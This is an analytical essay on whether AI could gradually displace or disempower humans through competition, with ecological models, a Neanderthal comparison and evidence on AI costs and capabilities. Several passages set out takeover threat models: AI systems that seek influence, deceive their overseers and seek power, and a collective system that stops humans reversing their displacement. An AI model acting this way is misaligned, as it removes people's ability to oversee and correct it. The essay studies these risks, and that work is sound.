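# Gradual displacement of humans by AI without conflict, and the comparison with the Neanderthals

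## What the argument claims and what has to be checked

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could displace humans from the economy and government, and perhaps drive them extinct, without any attack, plan or seizure of power. They reason that AI systems may come to do people's work faster, more cheaply and with better coordination, and that these advantages compound. Supporters of the argument often cite the Neanderthals, who vanished after *Homo sapiens* spread into their territory, as a precedent.

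The argument is about *competitive displacement*, in which one population or kind of agent loses its place to another that does better at the same things, whether or not anyone intends it. This differs from a *takeover*, in which AI systems seize control through deliberate, usually coordinated, action against people.

Suppose a maker of kitchen appliances employs twenty people to write its advertisements. It buys an AI system that drafts them from detailed briefs, and keeps four people to check the drafts. After a year with almost no corrections, the firm drops the checks. Then it stops writing briefs and tells the system to produce a new campaign like the last successful one. A campaign needs money and contractors, so the managers give the system a bank account and the authority to hire. After some good quarters, the board sees little reason to keep paying the managers. Nobody in this story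 has lied, stolen or disobeyed an instruction, and a board that refused to take these steps would have lost customers to a rival that took them. The steps come from an openly speculative story about companies in general in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). In that story, AI systems also come to make the decisions that chief executives and politicians make now, and people later lose control of the systems.

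*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the case from firms to whole societies. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as these stop depending on human participation. This could happen without AI systems coordinating to seek power, as long as companies, governments and individuals each follow their own incentives.

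"Without conflict" describes how the AI systems behave, and people may behave quite differently. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition, and include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to mobilise against AI, and thinks that merely anticipating very advanced systems could set off major social conflict. This objection is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that those who resist the pressure fall behind those who do not, and that firms which profit from AI will spend some of the profit on influencing governments and public opinion. The two sides therefore disagree about whether resistance would work, and the argument holds only if it would fail.

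### Losing share and losing livelihood

*Relative displacement* means that people have a shrinking share of income, resources or decisions, while their absolute standard of living may stay the same or even rise. *Absolute displacement* means that they lose resources, livelihoods or population outright, in the extreme case to the point of extinction. Kulveit and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between relative "disempowerment", in which people keep their purchasing power but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

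People's total income can rise even as their share of the economy's income falls. Suppose people receive all the income of an economy that produces 100 units a year. If the economy grows twentyfold while their share falls to a tenth, their income doubles to 200 units. If the economy grows only fivefold, the same fall in share leaves them with 50 units, half of what they started with. Their total income rises whenever the economy's growth factor, multiplied by the fraction of their share that they keep, is more than one. Even then, they could end up worse off if AI systems bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until necessities become unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues give this as one way relative loss could turn into absolute loss.

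The most common error in this debate is confusing relative decline with absolute decline. A graph of the human share falling toward zero looks like extinction, even though the number of people may be constant or growing. Conversely, someone who looks only at rising incomes may miss that people are losing power. The word "replacement" adds to the confusion because it can describe both a copywriter losing a job and a species dying out.

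### The five premises

To get from a small advantage to the end of humanity, the argument needs all of the following:

1. A small but lasting advantage compounds, until whoever has it replaces whoever lacks it.
2. AI systems will have such an advantage over people.
3. Competition will pass people's roles to AI systems, though nobody decides on the overall result.
4. Competition will not reliably favour AI systems that look after people.
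5. People who lose share will in the end lose their livelihoods or their lives.

If only the first three hold, the conclusion is relative displacement, in which AI systems would do most of the work and make most of the decisions without anyone having chosen that outcome. People might still be richer than they are today, through shares they own or payments from the state, so relative displacement need not mean poverty, let alone extinction. Kulveit and colleagues would still count it as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources to ends of its own choosing.

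The fourth premise is that competition would not favour systems that look after people. If it did, life with a small human share might be pleasant. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, allows for versions that could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems manage and control. Without such systems, people would have to rely on their property and the law. The fifth premise is that these would fail to protect them too. The argument depends most on this premise, because it is the only one that connects a shrinking human share to whether humans survive.

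Because each premise depends on the earlier ones, doubts about them compound. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that the first three are all true is about 51 per cent, and the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is an illustration, not an estimate. A false premise would not make AI safe, since a takeover or deliberate misuse could still lead to the same outcome.

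### Who has argued it, and how strongly

The best-known early version of the argument is Christiano's (2019) essay *What failure looks like*, which describes what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In the first half, society is steered by goals that are easy to measure, such as reported profit or reported crime. People get richer for a while, but they gradually lose control, and in the end their values are one force among many. In the second half, AI systems that seek influence for themselves cause a sudden breakdown from which people cannot recover. Some readers took the whole essay to describe a peaceful alternative to takeover. Christiano corrected them in the discussion under the essay, agreeing that a robot takeover follows shortly afterwards, perhaps on the order of a year. The essay is therefore weak support for displacement without conflict,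 although writers on the subject often cite it.

Hendrycks's main conclusion is that humanity could lose control of its future, because competition would favour AI systems that spread at people's expense. In his account, this could happen without the systems intending it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, adds that an AI system could put many people out of work without being aware of what a human is. Still, he expects the most successful systems to deceive their overseers and seek power, so his account also moves towards a takeover scenario.

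Of these arguments, Kulveit and colleagues' depends least on hostile machines. Their argument concerns a permanent loss of human influence, and they write only that this "could plausibly" lead to extinction. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher they quote, is much more confident. In 2024 he estimated an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050 in most of those cases. He suggests pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as causes, so even in his account the gradual part may be only the handover of control. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is.

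### Permanent disempowerment and extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three bad outcomes to avoid confusing them. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. After irreversible collapse, some people survive but can never restore the capacity for a viable civilisation. *Permanent disempowerment* means that people lose meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. A permanently disempowered humanity could be numerous, healthy and well off.

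In their view, extinction needs a separate argument. People live in scattered places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and can adapt, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would not kill everybody without some further mechanism. This bears directly on the fifth premise, because evidence that people would lose their jobs, the value of their votes or even their governments is not enough to show that they would die.

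They also show why the gradual route needs its own entry in any estimate of risk. Let E stand for reaching at least one of the permanent outcomes, and C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

An estimate that considers only disasters covers the first term on the right. Gradual disempowerment without a disaster belongs to the second term, and leaving that term out in effect sets it to zero.

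It is hard to show that a loss of influence is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people transfer authority to AI systems, their own influence erodes, and finally they lose any realistic means of restoring it. While the appliance maker can still cancel the contract and hire copywriters again, it has reached only the first stage. Even a long period without influence does not prove that the loss is permanent. That would take evidence that people will not be able to regain influence later.

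In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano suggested why displacement might become irreversible. By that point, he said, the collective system would be much more powerful than humans and could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change, and almost all of the "people" (his quotation marks) doing anything in the world would not want to reverse it. If he is right, peace in such a world would depend partly on the fact that people would lose a fight. Displacement could then leave humans in much the same position as a takeover, although they would have reached it differently. One commenter on the 2019 essay doubted that any halfway state would last, arguing that people will use fairly well-aligned AI systems to undo the damage as long as they have them, and will lose nearly everything once they can no longer do so. This seriously challenges the idea that relative displacement could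 be stable and comfortable, though the commenter offered it as a personal impression, not a finding.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone can put their goals out of reach. The argument for displacement therefore does not require an AI ruler or AI systems with ambitions. Control also comes in degrees and at different levels, and it always belongs to somebody in particular. At the appliance maker, the copywriters can no longer make a living from their trade, while the shareholders still set a goal of higher profits and achieve it. A claim that "humanity" has lost control should specify which people have lost it and over which of their goals.

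### Why the Neanderthals matter to the argument

The Neanderthals were close relatives of *Homo sapiens* who lived in Europe and in western and central Asia for several hundred thousand years. They made stone tools, used fire and hunted large animals. They disappeared roughly 40,000 years ago, several thousand years after *Homo sapiens* began to spread into their range. A little of their DNA survives in most people alive today.

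The Neanderthals are an attractive precedent because their case seems to support the whole chain of premises, including extinction. Other comparisons support less of the chain. Hendrycks points to tigers and gorillas, which are stronger than people and now depend on people for survival, but still exist. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, whose members lost relative power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution but survived.

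The Neanderthals' disappearance after *Homo sapiens* arrived is an example of competitive displacement only if *Homo sapiens* had a lasting advantage in the same way of life and gained ground because of it, without needing help from violence, climate or chance. The loss of that ground must also have caused the Neanderthals' extinction.

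## Calculating how a small advantage leads to replacement

The first of the five premises is that a lasting advantage compounds into replacement. It is the easiest to check because compounding is simple arithmetic, but the result proves less than "replacement" implies.

### The share equation

Let H be the size of the human population and A the size of the AI population, and suppose that both grow at constant rates. The *growth advantage*, s, is the difference between the two rates per unit of time. If humans grow at 1 per cent a year and AI at 11 per cent, s is 10 per cent a year, or 0.10. After t years,

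A/H = (A₀/H₀) × e^(st),

where A₀ and H₀ are the sizes at the start and e is about 2.718. The ratio A/H gives the odds of AI against humans, so a 1 per cent share for AI means odds of 1 to 99. Any growth that the two have in common cancels out of the ratio, and only the difference between them matters.

For AI's share of the total, x, the same relation becomes

dx/dt = s x (1 − x),

where dx/dt is the speed at which the share changes. The share moves slowly when x is close to 0, fastest at one half, and slowly again as x approaches 1. To go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, the odds have to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19, so the change takes 9.19/s years. That is about 919 years if s is 1 per cent a year, 92 years at 10 per cent and 9 years at 100 per cent.

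The early growth is easy to overlook. With s at 10 per cent, AI's share rises from 1 per cent to only about 2.7 per cent in the first decade. It passes one half after 46 years, when it is rising by 2.5 percentage points a year.

The growth rates need not be constant. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an environment that switches at random between good and bad generations. Over many generations, the logarithm of the ratio of two types' populations still grows at the difference between their long-run growth rates. The first premise is therefore right that the faster-growing type eventually outnumbers the slower one by any given factor.

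However, a population can be outnumbered without being replaced. Suppose there are 99 humans and 1 AI at the start, and s is 10 per cent a year. If humans grow at 1 per cent a year and AI at 11 per cent, then after 92 years there are about 248 humans and 24,600 AIs. The human share has fallen from 99 per cent to 1 per cent, while the number of humans has grown to two and a half times its starting level. If humans instead shrink by 5 per cent a year and AI grows by 5 per cent, then after the same 92 years there are 1 human and 99 AIs. The human share follows the same curve in both cases, so the share equation can establish relative displacement but not absolute displacement.

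### What turns a falling share into extinction

For a small advantage to lead to replacement, something has to stop the slower population from growing. *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) illustrates this with an imaginary bank that pays one depositor 2 per cent interest and another 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined balance reaches two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each depositor in proportion to his holdings. The depositor with the higher rate eventually has all the money, because a penny can't be divided and the other's shrinking balance falls to zero. Without the confiscations, both balances would keep growing. The limit on the total therefore causes one depositor to lose everything, and the difference in interest only determines which one.

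Hardin had geological time in mind. If the two men start with equal balances, the favoured one needs about 47,000 years to reach 99 per cent of the money, and his rival takes nearly 190,000 years to lose his last cent. An advantage this small is therefore irrelevant to forecasts about this century.

Bovier and Kraut (2026), in *Stochastic individual-based models*, a set of lecture notes on the mathematics of evolution, derive the same share equation for a gene variant in a population of constant size. In their model, a variant's numbers fall when its share falls, but only because the total is fixed. They also show that a very small advantage may not be enough to ensure replacement, because chance still visibly affects the outcome when the advantage is only about as large as one divided by the population size.

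### Competition for limited room

A more realistic calculation lets each population run into limits of its own. A single population with limited room grows according to

dH/dt = r H (1 − H/K).

Here r is the growth rate when there is plenty of room. K is the *carrying capacity*, the population that an environment can sustain when no competitor is present. Growth slows as H approaches K and stops when it gets there. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra extended this to two populations that get in each other's way. For humans and AI, their equations are

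dH/dt = rₕ H (1 − (H + αA)/Kₕ)

dA/dt = rₐ A (1 − (A + βH)/Kₐ).

rₕ and rₐ are the growth rates of humans and AI in uncrowded conditions, and Kₕ and Kₐ are their carrying capacities. The competition coefficient α is the number of humans whose room one unit of AI takes up. If α is 1, an extra unit of AI takes as much room from people as an extra person would, and if α is 0, it takes none. The coefficient β measures the effect of one human on AI in the same way. Together, α and β express *niche overlap*, the degree to which two competitors need the same limited resources. *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion in a population* uses coefficients of this kind to measure it.

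To find out who survives, ask whether each population could gain ground if it were rare and the other had filled its own room. A few AIs among Kₕ humans increase if Kₐ is greater than βKₕ. A few humans among Kₐ AIs increase if Kₕ is greater than αKₐ. There are four possibilities:

- If both conditions hold, humans and AI coexist.
- If only the first holds, AI drives humans out.
- If only the second holds, humans drive AI out.
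- If neither holds, the result depends on the starting numbers, and whichever side has a big enough head start drives the other out.

Bovier and Kraut prove that two populations coexist if and only if each can invade the other, except in a borderline case where the competitors are exactly matched.

Neither condition contains the growth rates rₕ and rₐ. Growth rates set the speed of the process, while carrying capacities and overlap determine which populations remain at the end. The exception is the fourth case, where growth rates can also affect how large a head start a population needs to win.

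Suppose that the carrying capacity is 100 for humans and 150 for AI, and that overlap is complete, so that α and β are both 1. Humans then shrink whenever the combined population is above 100, and AI grows whenever it is below 150. Between those totals, AI therefore replaces humans until there are 150 AIs and no humans. This would happen even if the human growth rate were ten times that of AI. Humans would fill empty space faster, but they would still shrink at totals where AI can grow. Replacement could be slow, however. If rₕ is 1 per cent a year, the last humans decline by half a per cent a year, which halves their number about every 140 years.

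If both coefficients are lowered to 0.4 and nothing else changes, both populations stop growing when H + 0.4A = 100 and A + 0.4H = 150, which gives about 48 humans and 131 AIs. The populations return to these numbers after any disturbance that leaves some of each.

| Competition coefficients (α = β) | Can a few AIs increase? | Can a few humans increase? | Final numbers, humans and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
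| 0 | Yes | Yes | 100 and 150 |
| 0.4 | Yes | Yes | about 48 and 131 |
| 1 | Yes | No | 0 and 150 |
| 2 | No | No | 100 and 0, or 0 and 150, depending on the start |

In the second row, humans survive indefinitely, but their population is less than half what it would be without AI. Discussions of replacement tend to skip this outcome, which is a severe loss in absolute numbers.

Partial overlap protects humans only as long as AI's carrying capacity does not grow too far beyond theirs. With these carrying capacities, humans survive only while α stays below two thirds. If α stays at 0.4, humans die out once AI's carrying capacity passes 250. That capacity depends on how many power stations, chip factories and data centres exist, so there is no reason to treat it as a constant.

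With both coefficients at 2, each side harms the other more than it harms itself. A few AIs among 100 humans would then dwindle, even though AI has the larger carrying capacity. A newcomer could displace the incumbents only by arriving in large numbers, so the gradual replacement from small beginnings described in the first premise could not happen.

### Competitive exclusion and its conditions

The row with full overlap is an instance of *competitive exclusion*, the ecological result that two populations cannot coexist indefinitely if the same resource limits them in the same way. Hardin summarized it as "Complete competitors cannot coexist" and gave three conditions: the two populations do not interbreed, they occupy the same niche in the same territory, and one multiplies at least slightly faster than the other. He thought the last condition always holds in practice, since no two real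 processes are exactly equal.

This is compatible with the finding that growth rates do not decide who survives, because "faster" means something different in each model. Bovier and Kraut write the growth of a single population as rn − cn², where n is its size and c is the pressure that individuals put on one another. Its carrying capacity is then r/c, so a higher growth rate also raises the carrying capacity unless c changes too. If everyone exerts the same pressure on everyone else, the population with the higher r wins. The outcome depends on which side can still grow when resources are nearly used up, so evidence that AI systems spread quickly while there is plenty of room is only weak evidence about who will win.

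Ecologists often call the result Gause's principle, after the biologist Georgii Gause, who tested the equations on microorganisms in the 1930s. Hardin objected to the name because Gause never stated the principle clearly and credited Lotka and Volterra. According to the course notes *Lecture 12*, when Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, together, one of them usually died out. He found that two species of yeast could coexist, because the alcohol they produced, rather than a shortage of food, limited their growth.

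Hardin also describes more than a decade of work by Thomas Park, who put two species of flour beetle into closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but under some fixed conditions the winner varied, and Park could not control the conditions tightly enough to make it consistent. So even when one species is certain to eliminate the other, it may not be certain which will survive.

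Hardin admits that observation cannot refute the principle taken by itself. If two apparently identical species go on living together, its defenders conclude that they must differ in some way nobody has noticed. Hardin defends this as normal for one part of a larger theory, and compares the principle to Newton's first law, which nobody can test in isolation either. A reply in *Science* a few months later, *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), found little justification for believing the principle as usually formulated, and warned that a "trite maxim" could lead people to neglect important evidence. The principle therefore cannot show that humans will disappear. It implies only that if people and AI systems turn out to need the same things in the same way, one side will disappear. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) had to show the same kind of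 overlap for the Neanderthals.

The conditional itself rests on four assumptions, and each can fail.

One assumption is that the same resource limits both populations. Two species that run short of different things can coexist. The usual extension of the rule, that there can be no more species than resources, does not always hold either. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, built a model in which any number of species coexist on four resources. They showed that earlier proofs to the contrary all assumed that growth rates are linear functions, which they call a very restrictive assumption.

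The environment also has to stay constant long enough for one competitor to replace the other. Savile (1960) writes in *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* that in the harshest parts of the Arctic, the physical environment often overrides competition, and related plants with extremely similar requirements frequently grow together. *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource* (2026) lists seasons and time delays among the features that modellers have added to see what lets competitors coexist.

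Replacement also requires that there be no refuge, meaning a place where the weaker competitor does better. *Backward bifurcations in spatial replicator models* (Freire, Gjini and Madec, 2026) distinguishes two cases. Spreading out does not save the weaker competitor if the other has the same advantage everywhere, but if the terms of competition vary from place to place, the two can sometimes coexist stably even where a calculation that ignores geography predicts exclusion. Scattered human settlements would therefore be a refuge only if people there could compete successfully with AI.

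The last assumption, that nobody changes behaviour, is the hardest to accept when the model is applied to people. It keeps the coefficients α and β constant even when one side is losing badly. Hardin noted that people restrain competition once they expect to lose it: firms form cartels or sell a slightly different product, workers form unions and press for minimum wages, and governments pass laws against monopoly. In the model, such measures lower the overlap or cap the competitor's carrying capacity. Jedlička expects this kind of resistance to AI, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to punish those who resist. Keeping the coefficients constant means taking a side in this dispute without arguing for it.

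### Where the calculation misleads

Most errors in these calculations come from the inputs, such as the assumption that s stays constant. If s starts at 1 per cent a year and doubles every decade, AI's share rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent in about 60 years, rather than the 919 it would take at a constant s. If s starts at 10 per cent a year and halves every twenty years, AI's share, again starting at 1 per cent, never exceeds about 15 per cent. A forecaster who measured s perfectly in the first year and assumed it was constant would be badly wrong in both cases.

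An advantage can also depend on how common its holder is. Freire and colleagues begin from a share equation in which each side has its own growth advantage when rare. If AI gains on humans by 10 per cent a year when AI is rare, and humans gain on AI by 5 per cent a year when humans are rare, AI's share rises to two thirds and stays there. This could happen if AI first took over the work it does best and then faced stiffer competition in the rest. For the first few years, the curve of AI's share would look almost the same as one that ends in complete replacement.

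A population can shrink over time even when its average yearly growth is positive. If it grows by 50 per cent in good years and shrinks by 40 per cent in bad ones, and the two are equally common, its average growth is 5 per cent a year. But after one good year and one bad year, it is 10 per cent smaller. Lo and Zhao's model therefore compounds growth rates that are averages of logarithms. This matters for AI because, as they point out, copies that share the same software and infrastructure can all fail at once.

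The unit of time matters even more. Lo and Zhao take one AI generation to be a cycle of training and deployment lasting between three months and a year, which gives 25 to 120 AI generations in a single human one. An advantage of "1 per cent per generation" means 4 per cent a year for AI generations of three months, but 0.04 per cent a year for human generations of 25 years. Going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent takes about 230 years in the first case and about 23,000 in the second. Large percentages are also ambiguous. If an s of 100 per cent a year is compounded continuously, the odds are multiplied by 2.72 every year and the change takes 9 years. If the odds only double every year, it takes 13.

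A graph of population shares also can't show whether people are dying out, because their share can fall while their number grows. That depends on the growth rate of the human population itself.

*Resource competition and technological diversity* applies the Lotka–Volterra equations to one technology replacing another. In the appliance maker's case, the competing populations would be advertisements written by people and advertisements written by AI, and the carrying capacity would be the number of advertisements the firm will pay for. Exclusion would mean that nobody hires copywriters any more, but the copywriters themselves belong to a different population with different limits.

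Finally, nobody has settled what an AI population consists of. It could be copies of a model, computing power, the income that AI systems earn or the decisions that they make, and one of these can rise while another falls. Suppose a company retires 1,000 copies of a small model and runs 100 copies of a new one, each of which needs twenty times as much computing power. Its AI population has fallen by 90 per cent if measured in copies, but doubled if measured in computing power. Lo and Zhao avoid the problem by defining one AI as a fixed quantity of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so that a larger model counts as several. This definition is consistent, but it measures hardware in use rather than influence.

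Changing the unit in which AI is counted also changes the numbers in the Lotka–Volterra equations, but not the outcome. If the unit is half as large, Kₐ in the example with full overlap goes from 150 to 300, α from 1 to 0.5 and β from 1 to 2. Humans still die out, because αKₐ, the number of humans whose room AI would take up at its carrying capacity, is still 150, which is more than the Kₕ of 100. A coefficient of 1 therefore means nothing until someone specifies how much computing power takes up the room of one person, and what that room consists of.

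## Checking the claimed advantages in efficiency and coordination

The second premise is that AI systems will have a lasting advantage over people. Its defenders mostly cite things that software can do and people cannot. Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, argues that most forecasters focus too much on how clever a single AI system will be and overlook what a firm could do by copying and merging its workers. The economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* covers similar ground, but its economy is made up of software emulations of human brains. Patel imagines descendants of today's language models that can do basically anything a person can. He is only "25% sure" that his picture is roughly right.

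### Which advantages compound

A fixed lead in cost or quality can be enough for displacement, because even a constant growth advantage s compounds into a growing share. Some of the claimed advantages would make s rise over time, while others arrive once and then stay the same size.

Copying does a bit of both. Training a system is expensive, but each extra copy costs only the computing power it runs on. Suppose that training costs $100 million and running one copy for a year costs $10,000. If the developer runs 1,000 copies for a year, each costs $110,000 in total. If it runs a million, each costs $10,100, and further copies can hardly lower the figure. The saving per copy is therefore a single step. The number of copies can keep growing, though, if their earnings pay for more hardware, and this growth compounds until chips or electricity run short. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation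 that tracks trends in AI, the computing power that companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files and running programs.)

An AI that runs continuously can work 168 hours a week, while a person normally works about 40, so its advantage in hours is fixed at about 4.2 times. An employer can also get round-the-clock work from people by hiring them in shifts, so the practical advantage depends on what those hours cost.

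Faster hardware and software can raise working speed repeatedly, but further increases soon do little to shorten a whole project. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a software project's time, a system that writes code ten times as fast cuts the project to 64 per cent of its original length. A system that writes code instantly cuts it only to 60 per cent.

A falling cost per task compounds for as long as it continues. Shared learning might compound too. Patel imagines a central AI that runs a company, sends out specialised copies of itself and absorbs what each of them learns. People need years to pass on the same knowledge. If more copies gather more experience, and that experience improves every copy, a leading firm would learn faster and extend its lead. Patel also expects AI firms to copy whole teams or companies that work well, which human firms can't do. These are conjectures about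 future systems, and he offers no measurements of either effect.

Patel's last claim is about coordination. Copies of one model could share a goal, so managers would not have to worry about employees who pursue their own interests. The copies could also exchange their internal representations without putting them into words, so he expects almost no miscommunication. This is closer to a one-time gain, since there is no further improvement once misunderstandings are gone, although it might let firms grow much larger than they are now. Patel cautions that even a perfectly coordinated firm would need an outside check on its plans, such as profit and loss, and that its shareholders would know far less than the AI that runs it.

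### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of what AI agents can do on their own. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a *50 per cent time horizon*, the task length at which METR expects an agent to have a 50 per cent chance of success. Task length here means the time a human expert needs, and the agent may take much more or less.

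In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a new set of software tasks. The horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. Since 2024 the horizon had doubled every 89 days, or grown about seventeenfold a year. A correction in March lowered the recent values by up to 20 per cent.

By May the best models had become too capable for the test. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success curve falls to one half, so to estimate it METR needs tasks that the model often fails. When a model completes nearly all of the tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest ones, and one lucky success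 can change it a lot. The slower growth in reported horizons since then is therefore weak evidence either way about the pace of progress.

A long horizon also doesn't mean that delegating a task to an agent saves human time. Suppose a person would need T hours for the task, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its result takes c hours. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the task from scratch, delegating takes an average of c + (1 − p)T hours of human time, so it saves time only if c is less than pT. For a 16-hour task at 50 per cent reliability, the check has to take under 8 hours. That is easy if an automatic test can tell good work from bad, as with much software, and harder for a legal strategy or a hiring decision.

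### What a task costs

The price studies all find that AI has become cheaper, but their estimates of how fast differ enormously. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used (fragments of text a model reads and writes) by the lowest listed price per token. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Among all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

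Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found an even faster fall, by a factor of 13 a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls 75-fold a year just after models first reach a given level, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

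*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports the slowest fall in price. It links 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and estimates that the price per token for models of equal capability fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. The whole fall came from new models that did more for a similar price, and there was no fall in the last seven months.

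| Study | What it prices | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | Falls 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given benchmark score, among the best-value models | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | A token from a model of given capability | Falls about 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | A completed task at given capability | Could be a rise or a fall |

Part of the gap arises because the studies track different things. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model saves more than list prices across the whole market suggest. This can't explain the whole gap, because the price per token of even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell only about 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. Price per token also leaves out changes in how many tokens a task takes.

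Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and reported a result in an early version of the paper, but withdrew it in the current version. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had counted tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. All the resulting intervals include zero. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 13-fold fall. The full report behind that figure, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), measures benchmark questions, which are much tidier than most paid work.

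Prices may also differ from the cost of providing the service, and Zhu warns that the gap may be large in a market with subsidised prices. Gundlach and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking separately at models that anyone can download and run, where competition leaves little room for a markup. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they still find that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year. This is the strongest evidence of an advantage that has been compounding.

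At the same time, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year, because they are bigger and produce more text before answering. An employer who has to match the best competitor may therefore pay more, even though last year's quality now costs less. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, found that one run of the same kind of task cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about 5.5 cents with GLM, a Chinese model, which is a roughly 150-fold difference.

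Even a large fall in the price of AI hardly helps once human work makes up most of the remaining cost. Suppose a copywriter charges the appliance maker $500 for an advertisement, while an AI draft costs $5 and a human check of it costs $100. Using AI then saves 79 per cent. If the price of the draft falls 13-fold, the total drops from $105 to a little over $100, and the saving rises to 80 per cent. The saving would grow much further only if the firm made checking cheaper or stopped doing it.

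### From faster coding to finished products

AI agents are strongest in software, which also has the most data, so it is a good place to look for an advantage in whole products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the later output of developers who adopted AI tools with that of similar developers who had not. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, developers saved 180 per cent more changes to their code and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases, the finished versions that users can install. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan, Demirer's business school.

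Demirer and colleagues think the reason is weak links, meaning that the steps in making a product that still depend on people hold back the rest. Another possibility is that each release now contains more. The figures imply more than twice as many code changes per release, but a count of releases can't show whether those changes made the software better. If they did, 30 per cent understates the productivity gain, though the weak response in downloads is evidence against this. In either case, 180 per cent is far off as a measure of that gain.

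*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a bottleneck in human code review at one company that had ordered its developers to double their output. Colleagues there normally review each proposed code change before it is accepted. As AI came to write about 90 per cent of these changes, their number grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. After the order, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to acceptance.

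The company dealt with this by sending more changes through automatic review and approval rather than by reviewing faster, and the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. If these percentages apply to the same period as the growth in volume, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. So human review is a real bottleneck, but a firm can remove it if it accepts the risk, and the study gives no reason to assume that firms will always keep people in the process. The speed is an advantage only if its benefits outweigh the harm from mistakes in the unreviewed changes.

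Timing people on individual tasks, the usual way to study productivity, has become less informative. METR noted in February 2026 that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once. A task that takes an hour from start to finish may need only ten minutes of the developer's attention.

### Do many agents work better than one?

Patel expects copies of one model to coordinate far better than employees do. Researchers have already tested copies of one model working together, though today's agents are much weaker than the ones he has in mind.

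The hardest part of such an experiment is making the comparison fair. Ten agents usually use more computing power than one, and they may do better only for that reason. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) holds the model, tools and questions constant but lets total computing power vary, since some ways of organising agents unavoidably need more. That is reasonable for someone who wants the best result however much computing power it takes. To find out whether AI coordination is efficient, researchers have to match the computing power too.

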